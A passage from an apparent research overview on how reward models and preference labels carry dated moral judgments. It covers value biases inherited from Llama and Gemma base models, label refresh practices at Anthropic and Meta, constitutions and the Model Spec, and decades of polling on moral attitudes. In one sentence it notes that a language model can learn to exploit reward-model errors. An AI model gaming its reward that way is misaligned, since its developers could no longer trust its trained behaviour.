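The overall match with everyone in PRISM, the international dataset, ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across reward models. But the match depends partly on how spread out a model's scores are. Doubling the three scores in the example would keep the answers in the same order but lower the match to 0.72. A reward model that gave all three answers the same score would get 0.85.

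The order of the groups is more informative, and it was fairly similar across the seven models (average correlation 0.67). The closest matches were people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

This is odd if reward models simply reproduce their annotators' opinions, because most annotators in the published surveys had degrees. Some of the seven models learned from a language model's labels, which may partly explain the result. The result may also have little to do with values, because a reward model whose scores are close together has nearly even shares and will look most like whichever groups disagree most among themselves.

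Elle also tried to steer the models toward particular groups, for example by adding a short self-description or an instruction to answer as a member of the group. The effects were very small (0.06 to 0.15), and most models matched the target group better without the added text. A developer therefore can't expect a reward model trained on one pool of annotators to judge as another pool would just by naming a group in the prompt.

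OpinionQA came out in 2023, so a reward model that closely matches its survey answers may not match what the same groups think now.

### When audits disagree

Two tests of the same moral quality can give opposite results. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models on bias, safety and morality, and studied five closely. One of the five, ArmoRM, scored sentences with "he" and "she" almost evenly on one gender-bias test. On another, it scored the gender-stereotyped sentence above the anti-stereotyped one in about two-thirds of pairs, the worst result of the five.

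The wording of the prompt mattered even more. On one set of everyday moral judgments, a large reward model picked the acceptable action 39 percent of the time, worse than guessing. When the prompt included an explicit instruction, it did so 99.6 percent of the time. Someone who tested only the first prompt might have concluded that the model was very bad at moral judgments.

### How far a reward model follows its labels

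*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) examined how training on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset, changed a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. It compared a version trained only on other datasets with one also trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 tagged the texts in HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the intended ones, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive tone. A regression then estimated how many points each feature added to a text's score with the others held constant.

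Harmless texts scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones before training on HH-RLHF and 2.09 points higher afterward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this change would raise a harmless answer's chance of beating an otherwise similar harmful one from 30 to 89 percent. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. So training on the labels instilled the intended values, but a better-written answer still had an advantage over an equally helpful and harmless one.

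The reward model agreed with 57 percent of the human labels before this training and 74 percent after it. It still gave the higher score to the rejected answer in 26 percent of pairs, including 8 percent that the earlier version had ranked correctly:

| Before training on HH-RLHF | After | Share of pairs | GPT-4's agreement with the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the label | Agreed | 48% | 86% |
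| Disagreed | Agreed | 26% | 74% |
| Disagreed | Disagreed | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed | Disagreed | 8% | 47% |

Some of this resistance is probably reasonable, because the labels are noisy. Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with the labels, and GPT-4's tags for helpfulness and harmlessness did not distinguish between the two answers in 73 percent of pairs. Where the reward model consistently disagreed with the human label, GPT-4 usually did too.

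Revel and colleagues also suggest that the two models may agree because they share associations from pretraining. If so, some of the labels both models rejected may have been sincere moral judgments that differed from the usual view in online text. The models' agreement can't show which explanation is right, and Revel and colleagues had no access to the pretraining data to check.

### Scoring every possible word

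The best evidence on pretraining comes from asking reward models, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model works with. Meta's Llama 3 models have about 128,000 and Google's Gemma models about 256,000, which is few enough to test them all.

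Two of the reward models shared a developer and preference data but had different base models. The one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

The 2025 paper also found low scores for words that name groups of people, including "homosexuals", "Black people" and "Jews". This may be a side effect of training for harmlessness. If such words appear mostly in hateful answers that annotators rejected, the reward model can learn to penalize the words themselves, which is presumably the opposite of what the annotators wanted.

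In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) then tested whether "Love" and "Freedom" were part of a wider pattern. They ran ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, on 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The answers were words that psychologists had sorted into two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion covers relationships ("love", "family", "friendship").

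On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing, so the Llama-based models were not just scoring agency words higher on every question. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Communion words outnumbered agency words in the ten best answers for both groups, by an average of five to zero for Gemma and 3.67 to 2.33 for Llama.

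A second dictionary, based on moral foundations theory, gave less clear results. On the positive questions, words about authority and fairness ranked higher with Llama, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity ranked higher with Gemma. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity were in the same direction when the question was about the worst thing, so they may partly reflect how each model scores those words in general.

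### Tracing the difference to the base model

Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion in the word probabilities of a small Llama model and a small Gemma model. The split appeared in the instruction-tuned versions and also in the pretrained versions, which had not yet been trained on any human comparisons.

They also compared the two families with a formula that turns RLHF around. In the exact solution, training multiplies an answer's old probability by exp(r/β). If p is a word's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is therefore

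r = β · log(q/p) + a constant

Very rare words can distort this measure. A scrap of code with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama has a log ratio of 13.8, although neither model would ever give it as an answer. The researchers therefore weighted each log ratio by the word's average probability:

score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

The scrap of code now scores about 0.000007. The researchers applied this formula to all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and "Love" was always one of the bottom two tokens. The gap generally grew with model size, so bigger base models don't seem to remove the difference.

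### How much preference data it takes

Existing reward models differ in many ways besides their base models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and trained both on the same preference data with the same settings.

When the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models were trained on about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between them was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first few thousand of 9,578 steps as the Llama-based model moved toward communion words and the Gemma-based model toward agency words. The remaining gap then stayed roughly constant.

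The team also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different dataset, Unified Feedback. The source of the data had little effect, but the quantity mattered, and mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

That figure is not a general threshold. Reward models built on Qwen, a family of Chinese models, leaned toward communion even more than Gemma's did, and they still differed from the other two after about 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too. The controlled runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Training the whole network might remove more of the difference with the same data.

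Ghazaryan and Dönmez offer some independent support. In their larger set of models, the base model's family predicted avoidance of racial and religious stereotypes better than rank on a standard benchmark did. But models in the same family often share preference data too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

One-word answers are very different from advice, and no one has tested whether a Llama-based reward model would score the two messages to the brother with the 800 dollars differently from a Gemma-based one. The 2025 paper found similar patterns in longer sequences, but these came from a computer search for the highest and lowest scores and were not ordinary replies. Common words also tend to get higher scores than rare ones, and the Llama and Gemma families divide text into tokens differently.

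### Which stage of training sets a model's values

Most reward models start from a language model that has already learned to imitate sample answers through supervised fine-tuning, and those answers carry values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked Llama and Qwen models through fine-tuning and preference training. At intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on topics such as abortion and immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed.

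Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. When one Llama model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, shifted its answers toward support for immigration instead. Neither dataset's makers set out to teach a view on immigration. The model trained on WildChat probably picked up its neutrality from GPT-3.5's cautious answers.

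Preference training on HH-RLHF and another popular dataset, UltraFeedback, did much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe its effect as minimal or none. That slightly overstates the result, since support for action on climate change rose by 20 points in one run that used a reward model. They attribute the small effects to the data, in which the chosen and rejected answers mostly took similar positions and differed in style, so the labels contained little information about values.

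To test this explanation, they wrote pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supporting answers were preferred, DPO, which trains the language model directly on the pairs, raised one model's support for immigration by 53 points. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition. Training through a reward model still changed almost nothing, probably because of the penalty for diverging from the starting model. A weaker penalty allowed larger shifts.

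Two other teams also found lasting effects from the earlier stages. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base model and its pretraining data had persistent effects compared with the choice of feedback dataset or training method. A Google DeepMind team gave pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the usual supervised fine-tuning. On safety tests, these models behaved much like the finished products, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The team warns that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

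These results suggest that the annotators who compare answers have less influence on a model's values than the standard account of RLHF implies. The problem of dated judgments remains, because the sample answers also came from particular people or an older model, and the pretraining text is older still.

### What a refresh would leave in place

Suppose two developers train reward models on the same 50,000 labels but start from different base models. Both reward models then score answers to a woman who asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near her father, who lives alone. If the labels include many cases like hers, both can learn how the annotators judged them. If there are hardly any, the scores depend more on what each base model already associates with a good answer, so one reward model could give a higher score to taking the job and the other to staying.

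The same reasoning applies when a developer collects new labels and retrains the reward model on them. If the base model stays the same, its older associations will probably still affect the scores wherever the new labels are sparse. How much of an earlier period's morality would survive retraining is unknown, because Christian and colleagues compared different families of models, not older and newer versions of one family. Moving to a newer release of the base model might not help much either, since the Llama 3 releases they examined all leaned toward "Freedom".

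In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a test of a refresh. They used supervised fine-tuning on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answered differently to give 11 copies of a Llama model leanings from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. They then trained each copy again on new mixtures of the two parties' answers.

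A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture of the two parties' answers brought every copy back to the middle. DPO on an even mixture changed the copies little, and the most partisan ones became balanced only when a clear majority of the answers came from the other party. Some copies that went through GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, did not become balanced with any mixture.

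Liu and colleagues tested language models on multiple-choice questions, not reward models, and the leanings they tried to remove came from fine-tuning instead of pretraining. Still, the experiment is a warning for developers who plan to update a model with further training. If opinion on a question had moved from 90 percent in favor to an even split, DPO on up-to-date labels could leave the model close to its old position.

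## How often preference data are refreshed

Liu and colleagues imitated a developer who retrains a model on up-to-date answers. Real developers collect new labels, sometimes every week, but mainly to keep the reward model accurate as the language model changes. The labels can then stay in use for years.

### Collection in rounds

A reward model can become outdated within weeks for purely technical reasons. Suppose an early language model often answers the woman with the 800 dollars by drafting a rude message to her brother. Annotators reject the rude drafts, the reward model learns to score them low, and the language model stops writing them. The reward model then has to compare polite drafts with each other, and few of its labels cover such comparisons. Its scores become less reliable, and with further training the language model can learn to exploit the errors.

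The usual remedy is to have annotators compare the current model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues describe a loop in which developers collect comparisons of answers from the best model so far, train a new reward model on those comparisons, use it to train a new language model, and repeat. They made limited use of this loop for InstructGPT, where most comparisons involved answers from models that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning.

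Anthropic's 2022 paper on its helpful and harmless assistant went further. For about five weeks, the team gave crowdworkers an updated model roughly once a week and retrained on their choices. It had found its reward models less reliable among high-scoring answers, and better models produced more of those to compare. The comparisons in HH-RLHF came from three stages of the project:

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
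|---|---|---|
| The initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several answers, picked by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| The models updated weekly | 22,000 | None |

Anthropic's weekly updates added no new judgments about harm, although helpfulness labels carry some moral content too. About 95 percent of the harmlessness labels were for the initial model's answers. Someone who heard that Anthropic refreshed its data every week could easily assume this included labels on dangerous or hateful requests.

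Meta also collected comparisons in weekly batches. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 batches. Meta collected new comparisons on its latest model before each round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the answers it scores change. According to the model card, the newest tuning data are from July 2023, an unusually clear date for a commercial system.

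Meta also trained Llama 2's safety reward model on about 44,000 of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. These were more than a year old when Llama 2 came out, and they recorded the choices of crowdworkers whom Anthropic had given no definition of "harmful".

Meta ran six rounds of post-training for Llama 3, each with new human comparisons. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained each round's reward model on all the preference data available by then, but used only the latest batches for DPO. The older labels still affected the language model indirectly, because the reward model helped choose the answers that the language model was trained to imitate.

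### How long labels stay in use

The publication date is often the only date available for a public dataset, and it shows only the latest time annotators could have made the labels. PRISM is an exception because its researchers reported the months in which they collected the ratings.

Old preference datasets are still widely downloaded. Revel and colleagues report about 108,000 downloads of HH-RLHF in one month in mid-2024, down from 330,000 the month before. Many of these downloads were probably automated, so they don't show how many models were trained on the data. The OpenAssistant reward models in the same study were trained partly on even older labels, the comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 summarization project.

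Old labels can also reach a new model inside a newer dataset. In 2024, Skywork, a Chinese AI developer, assembled preference pairs from existing datasets, including Nvidia's HelpSteer2. Christian and colleagues used those pairs in a 2026 experiment, so some of its labels were at least two years old.

The training data for Skywork's next reward models, which were among the highest-scoring open ones of 2025, have no single date. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes the data as 26 million pairs, with some labels verified by people and the rest curated by language models using those labels as guidance.

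| Labels | Collected | Latest known use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summary comparisons | By 2020 | In reward models that Revel and colleagues studied in 2024 |
| HH-RLHF | By 2022 | Bhatia and colleagues trained models on it in 2025; Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyzed it in 2026 |
| Meta's comparisons for Llama 2 | Weekly batches, up to July 2023 | Llama 2, released in 2023 |
| PRISM | November and December 2023 | Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed it in 2026 |
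| HelpSteer2 | By mid-2024 | In the Skywork pairs that Christian and colleagues used in 2026 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | By 2025 | Nvidia's reward models of 2025 |
| Skywork's 26 million pairs | Mixed dates, up to mid-2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2, released in 2025 |

The leading companies rarely publish when they collected the preference data for their current models. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the exact day in January 2026 when the company shortened GPT-5.2's default thinking time, but the entries that introduce new models don't date the human judgments used to train them. The labels may still be recent, since a company could collect new ones every week without announcing it.

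### What a refresh changes

A developer who reports fresh preference data may have changed the prompts and answers, the annotators, or the rules. These changes have very different effects on the reward model's moral content.

Suppose a user wants to get rid of mice, and 60 percent of annotators prefer the answer that recommends glue traps while 40 percent prefer the one that recommends snap traps. The annotators are following instructions like InstructGPT's, whose definition of harm left out animal suffering.

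If the developer only collects new prompts and answers, annotators may compare advice about rats, or an answer about sealing the gaps in the wall. The reward model then scores the current model's answers more accurately, but the mice carry about as much weight in its scores as before. As far as published accounts show, the weekly batches at Anthropic and Meta mainly added new prompts and answers.

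If the developer keeps the instructions but hires new annotators, the moral judgments in the data can change, because annotators still use their own judgment where the instructions leave room. Suppose 70 percent of the new pool prefers the snap traps. If the developer keeps ten old batches and adds one new batch of the same size, support for snap traps in the combined data rises only from 40 to about 43 percent. The two answers tie after five new batches, and snap traps lead after the sixth. A screening test could slow this change further if it rejected applicants who disagreed with the researchers about animals.

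If the developer rewrites the definition of harm to include animal suffering, the same annotators may at once start preferring the answer that recommends snap traps, but their old labels stay in the data. Meta's August 2025 revision was a change of this kind.

Frequent collection of preference data is weak evidence that a reward model reflects current moral judgments, because annotators may still be following old instructions. One company could collect labels every week for five years under the same instructions, while another could collect them only once a year but rewrite its instructions each time.

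### How AI feedback moves the date

In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human annotator and applies written principles. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced the best-known version, used AI feedback for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. The judging model received a conversation, two possible answers and one principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and selected the answer that fitted the principle better.

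The label was the probability p that the judge gave to answer A. The training loss for the pair becomes

loss = −p · log P(A over B) − (1 − p) · log P(B over A)

With one human pick, p is always 1 or 0. If an AI judge gives A a probability of 0.8, training moves the scores toward a gap of 1.39 points and no further, so even a single AI label can represent uncertainty.

Judgments made this way depend partly on when the principles were written. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he would rather talk to it than to his sister. Answer A tells him he can always come to the chatbot instead. Answer B is just as warm but asks what happened between them. OpenAI says that on October 27, 2025, it added a section to its rules that discourages language likely to increase isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. A judge using the new text has an explicit reason to prefer B, regardless of what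 annotators chose in earlier years.

AI feedback also makes it faster to apply a new rule to old data. If a person needs one minute per comparison, relabeling 50,000 pairs takes 833 hours of work, whereas many copies of a model could do it in an afternoon. It isn't clear that any company relabels its old pairs each time it revises its rules.

The date of a judging model's moral judgments also depends partly on its training data. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the October 2026 revision of OpenAI's rules includes guidance on following social norms. A judging model can apply such a rule only if it has already learned something about those norms, and it learns much of this from its training data. If people had recently changed their minds about whether it is rude to end a friendship by text message, the model might still apply the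 2026 rule using norms from 2023.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom", Anthropic says it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because of the role of human text in Claude's training. Anthropic can add or remove such words when it revises the constitution, but the judge's understanding of them will still come partly from older text.

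Earlier preference labels can also affect the judging model. In some of the 2022 experiments, that model had already been trained with RLHF on crowdworkers' helpfulness labels. According to the part of Anthropic's announcement quoted in *Claude's new constitution* (skybrian, 2026), Claude now uses the constitution to rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later versions of Claude on those rankings. Some judgments that crowdworkers made in 2022 could therefore persist through several generations of models even if nobody used the original labels again, though how much of them survives is unknown.

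### Revision dates of the constitution and the Model Spec

Anthropic's constitution describes the values and behavior the company wants from Claude. Anthropic published the first version in May 2023 and a new one on January 21, 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports. It made at least one smaller change in between, adding a principle on respect for disability rights that is described in the March 2024 model card for Claude 3. That principle came from a project that asked members of the American public to suggest and vote on principles. The January 2026 version still appeared to be current in late November.

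OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in May 2024. *OpenAI revises Model Spec for enhanced AI behavior* (2025), a news report, covers the second version, and the company's release notes date four later ones. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the version of October 29, 2026. There may be others, because OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would not write a blog post for every update.

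| Date | Document | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Constitution | First version |
| March 2024 | Constitution | New principle on disability rights |
| May 2024 | Model Spec | First version |
| February 12, 2025 | Model Spec | More emphasis on customization and intellectual freedom |
| September 12, 2025 | Model Spec | Principles for agents that act in the world |
| October 27, 2025 | Model Spec | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance |
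| December 18, 2025 | Model Spec | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| January 21, 2026 | Constitution | New version that explains its reasons at length |
| August 18, 2026 | Model Spec | Clearer rules on relationships with teenagers and on false premises |
| October 29, 2026 | Model Spec | Reorganization around five values |

An updated model spec may contain little new moral content. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the latest version with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the firmest prohibitions unchanged. The largest moral change he identified was the deletion of whole sections on loving humanity and being curious, which OpenAI described as removing style guidance. Mowshowitz rightly objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style, but one of the five new values is "act with care", so it is hard to guess how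 the deletion would change a judge's choices.

The Model Spec's date also doesn't show when a model learned its contents. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually aims to describe behavior zero to three months ahead of the present, and that training may lag behind a revision. When OpenAI published the October 2026 version, it acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

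Developers sometimes update a model's training before they publish the corresponding guidance. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, to respond better to people in distress. It expanded the Model Spec's guidance on mental health 24 days later. Anthropic's constitution also became public after training. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values in late 2025. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training, and Anthropic published the full constitution in January 2026.

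Neither company revises its document on a fixed schedule tied to changes in public morals. OpenAI says the usual reasons for an update are public feedback, problems found in testing, changes in its safety policies, and new products. Public feedback could bring in a new moral view, and the company credits several changes in September 2025 to a project that collected public input. But many updates have other causes. The August 2026 revision, for instance, removed guidance that only older models had needed.

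The people who decide on revisions are also different from the annotators. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final text. Anthropic warns in its constitution that parts of the document may look "deeply wrong in retrospect" and promises to revise it. Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the constitution doesn't specify who has to approve revisions.

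### What human labels still do

Both companies have described a shift away from human labels, but neither has said how far it has gone. In the first Model Spec, OpenAI said it intended to use the document as guidelines for researchers and data labelers producing RLHF data. It was also working on ways for models to learn from the document directly. When human annotators use the Spec as guidelines, revising it would change the rules they follow.

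OpenAI described a more direct method later that year in *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024). It teaches a model the text of safety specifications and trains it to reason about them before answering. A second model, which also has the relevant text, scores the answers, so nobody has to write or label them by hand. By March 2026, OpenAI described this as one of several techniques, with different ones for personality, safety limits and following instructions. Some of these could still depend heavily on human labels, and others hardly at all.

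Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes a process for training traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Claude writes messages, answers them and ranks its own answers, and a preference model learns from the rankings. Claude generated all the data, but Anthropic's researchers chose the traits and closely checked how each one changed the model's behavior. Their judgment therefore replaced that of crowdworkers at this stage, and the rankings partly reflect the researchers' views at the time they chose the traits.

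The constitution now has a wider role. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses it directly in training, including to rank responses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, describes a process in which the model critiques and revises its own answers instead of relying solely on human feedback. Nolan's word "solely" suggests that some human feedback remains. Anthropic aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with the constitution, presumably including any instructions to annotators.

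None of these accounts gives the share of labels that people still make. Figures were published for the 2022 experiment on constitutional AI, which used about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness and 183,000 AI comparisons for harmlessness. People therefore made about 43 percent of the comparisons behind that preference model, and a new constitution would not have changed their choices.

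## How fast public moral attitudes change compared with the data

The more opinion has changed since 2022, the more it matters that a label dates from that year. Preference datasets rarely repeat a question from year to year, but pollsters have done so for decades. Their results show how fast moral views can change, but are only a rough guide to labels, because survey respondents give a view on an issue, whereas annotators choose between two pieces of text.

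### Questions that pollsters have repeated for decades

Every May, the polling company Gallup (2026) reads Americans a list of behaviors. For each one, respondents say whether they "personally believe that in general it is morally acceptable or morally wrong", regardless of whether it should be legal. In 2001, 40 percent said gay or lesbian relations were morally acceptable. The figure reached 71 percent in 2022, fell to 64 percent in 2023 and was 62 percent in 2026.

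Gallup also asks whether the law should recognize marriages between same-sex couples "as valid, with the same rights as traditional marriages". Support rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 71 percent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 68 percent in 2025 and 65 percent in 2026. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026) report for the Associated Press that support is still declining among Republicans.

Approval of marriage between Black and white people took much longer to become the majority view. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* reports that approval rose from 4 percent in 1958 to 94 percent in 2021, though the first poll used different wording. Approval was 36 percent in 1978, and Gallup did not record a majority until the 1990s.

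Averages over such long periods can hide years in which attitudes barely changed. The *homosex* question in the General Social Survey, an academic survey of Americans, is "What about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex?" Respondents choose one of four answers, from "always wrong" to "not wrong at all". In unweighted counts of those who chose one of the four, the share who said "not wrong at all" was 11 percent in 1973 and 13 percent in 1990, then rose to 22 percent by 1993 and 61 percent by 2022. A label from 1990 would therefore have started to look dated within three years, even though one from 1973 would have been about as accurate 17 years later.

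Few attitudes change as fast as support for same-sex marriage, which rose from 11.6 percent in 1988 to 59.2 percent in 2016. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, compared 483 attitudes in the GSS and found that this one had changed more, and more quickly, than any other. Rosenfeld's example of a typical attitude is support for legal abortion when a poor woman can't afford more children, which shifted by only five points in 44 years.

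Some judgments have hardly changed, including that of marital affairs in Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors*. Others have become stricter. The Death Penalty Information Center (2026) reports a record low in the share of Americans who find the death penalty morally acceptable. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of five of 20 behaviors fell by six to nine points in a single year, including birth control, which went from 90 to 83 percent. Only about 750 people answered each question, and the margin of error was five points, so some of the smaller drops may be partly noise.

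The best-known international series comes from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. Respondents rate homosexuality from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), and Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) counts answers from 1 to 4. Each date is the last year of a survey wave, so "2022" can mean any year from 2017 to 2022. By this measure, Our World in Data's *Homophobic attitudes have fallen in Western Europe and the United States* shows large declines in negative views, while its *Hostility toward homosexuality remains common in many of the world’s largest countries* shows little change in China and an increase in India.

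*A liberalisation in attitudes?* (Clery, 2023) describes four decades of growing acceptance of same-sex relations in Britain, followed by a sudden fall in support for letting people change the sex on their birth certificates.

| View | Country | Earlier | Latest | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law should recognize same-sex marriage | US | 27% (1996) | 65% (2026) | +1.3 points |
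| Approve of marriage between Black and white people | US | 4% (1958) | 94% (2021) | +1.4 |
| Same-sex relations are never wrong | Britain | 17% (1983) | 67% (2022) | +1.3 |
| Homosexuality is never or rarely justified | US | 75% (1984) | 28% (2022) | −1.2 |
| Homosexuality is never or rarely justified | India | 52% (2004) | 65% (2022) | +0.7 |
| Affairs are acceptable | US | 7% (2001) | 8% (2025) | 0.0 |
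| Abortion should be legal for a poor woman who can't afford more children | US | 49% (1972) | 44% (2016) | −0.1 |
| The death penalty is acceptable | US | 71% (2006) | 52% (2026) | −1.0 |
| Changing one's gender is acceptable | US | 46% (2021) | 38% (2026) | −1.6 |
| People should be able to change the sex on their birth certificate | Britain | 53% (2019) | 30% (2022) | −7.7 |

The way a pollster asks a question can change the result as much as several years of shifting attitudes. In March 2004, 33 percent of Americans told Gallup that they supported same-sex marriage. In May, when other questions about gay rights and relations came first, 42 percent did. In July, without those questions, the figure was 32 percent.

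Polls on abortion also differ in the answers they offer. The Pew Research Center (2026) included "not a moral issue", which 31 percent of Americans chose, while 21 percent called abortion morally acceptable and 47 percent called it wrong. Gallup does not offer that option, and 49 percent of its respondents called abortion acceptable. Pollsters can also change a question by accident. *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes* (Rosenfeld, 2023) reports that this happened to the GSS question on same-sex marriage in 2021 and 2022. A developer who edits the guidelines between two batches of labels could likewise mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in annotators' moral views.

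### Generational replacement and changed minds

Public opinion can shift even if nobody changes their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views become adults. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* (2019) reports that in 1972, 42 percent of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries, including 55 percent of those born before 1928 but only 25 percent of the youngest adults. By 2019, only a quarter of Americans wanted a ban, but opinion within each of these generations had barely changed.

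Generational replacement is slow, though. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 78 percent of adults under 35 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 52 percent of those aged 55 and over. Even if 2 percent of adults died each year and as many young people took their place, a gap of 26 points would raise overall support by only about half a point a year. Many people must also have changed their minds, because support rose almost three times as fast as that between 1996 and 2025.

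That seems to be unusual. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used GSS interviews with the same people on three occasions, about two years apart. If someone gives a new answer in the second interview, she may have changed her mind for good, or she may have had a passing thought or misheard the question. The third interview helps to distinguish these cases. Kiley and Vaisey predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

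expected y₃ = α + φβ·y₂ + (1 − φ)β·y₁

In this equation, y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the three answers, α is a constant, and β measures how well the first two answers predict the third. The weight on the more recent of the first two answers is φ. If people have settled views and only deviate from them temporarily, the first two answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If changes in their views persist, φ moves toward 1.

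For example, between the first and second interviews, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer on whether abortion should be legal after rape. If all these changes had been temporary, about 129 people would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. The difference of 18 people is less than 1 percent of the sample.

Of the 183 attitudes and behaviors that Kiley and Vaisey examined, 75 showed no sign of lasting individual change between 2006 and 2014. For most of the 183, they estimate that less than 1 percent of people made a lasting change over two years. All six questions about gay rights were exceptions. Support for legalizing marijuana also grew quickly in those years, but mainly because younger generations replaced older ones.

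*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) is a follow-up that reports 536 tests on the same material using a different statistical method. A model of settled views fitted the answers better in 71 percent of the tests, a model of lasting change fitted better in 16 percent, and the rest were inconclusive. The method can detect that some people changed their minds but not how many.

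Four years is a short time to look for changes in attitude, and later researchers used longer studies. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) examined six long-running panels and found that people do make lasting changes, but that these are small compared with the differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* reached a similar conclusion from 609 questions in seven surveys across five countries. It also found that individual change was less common among US college graduates than among other Americans.

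This affects how a developer should refresh its labels. A developer that kept the same annotators for ten years, most of them graduates, would probably collect much the same moral judgments each time, even as the public changed. Replacing them with people in their twenties would bring in a new generation's views, but those can be far from the public's. On same-sex marriage, Americans under 35 are 13 points more supportive than adults as a whole. The rest of the public may not follow the young, because overall support has fallen since 2023.

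### Which issues move fastest

Pontus Strimling and colleagues studied 74 moral issues to find out why opinion changes much faster on some than on others. According to Stockholm University, they found that positions more strongly connected to arguments about fairness and harm gain more support, and gain it faster.

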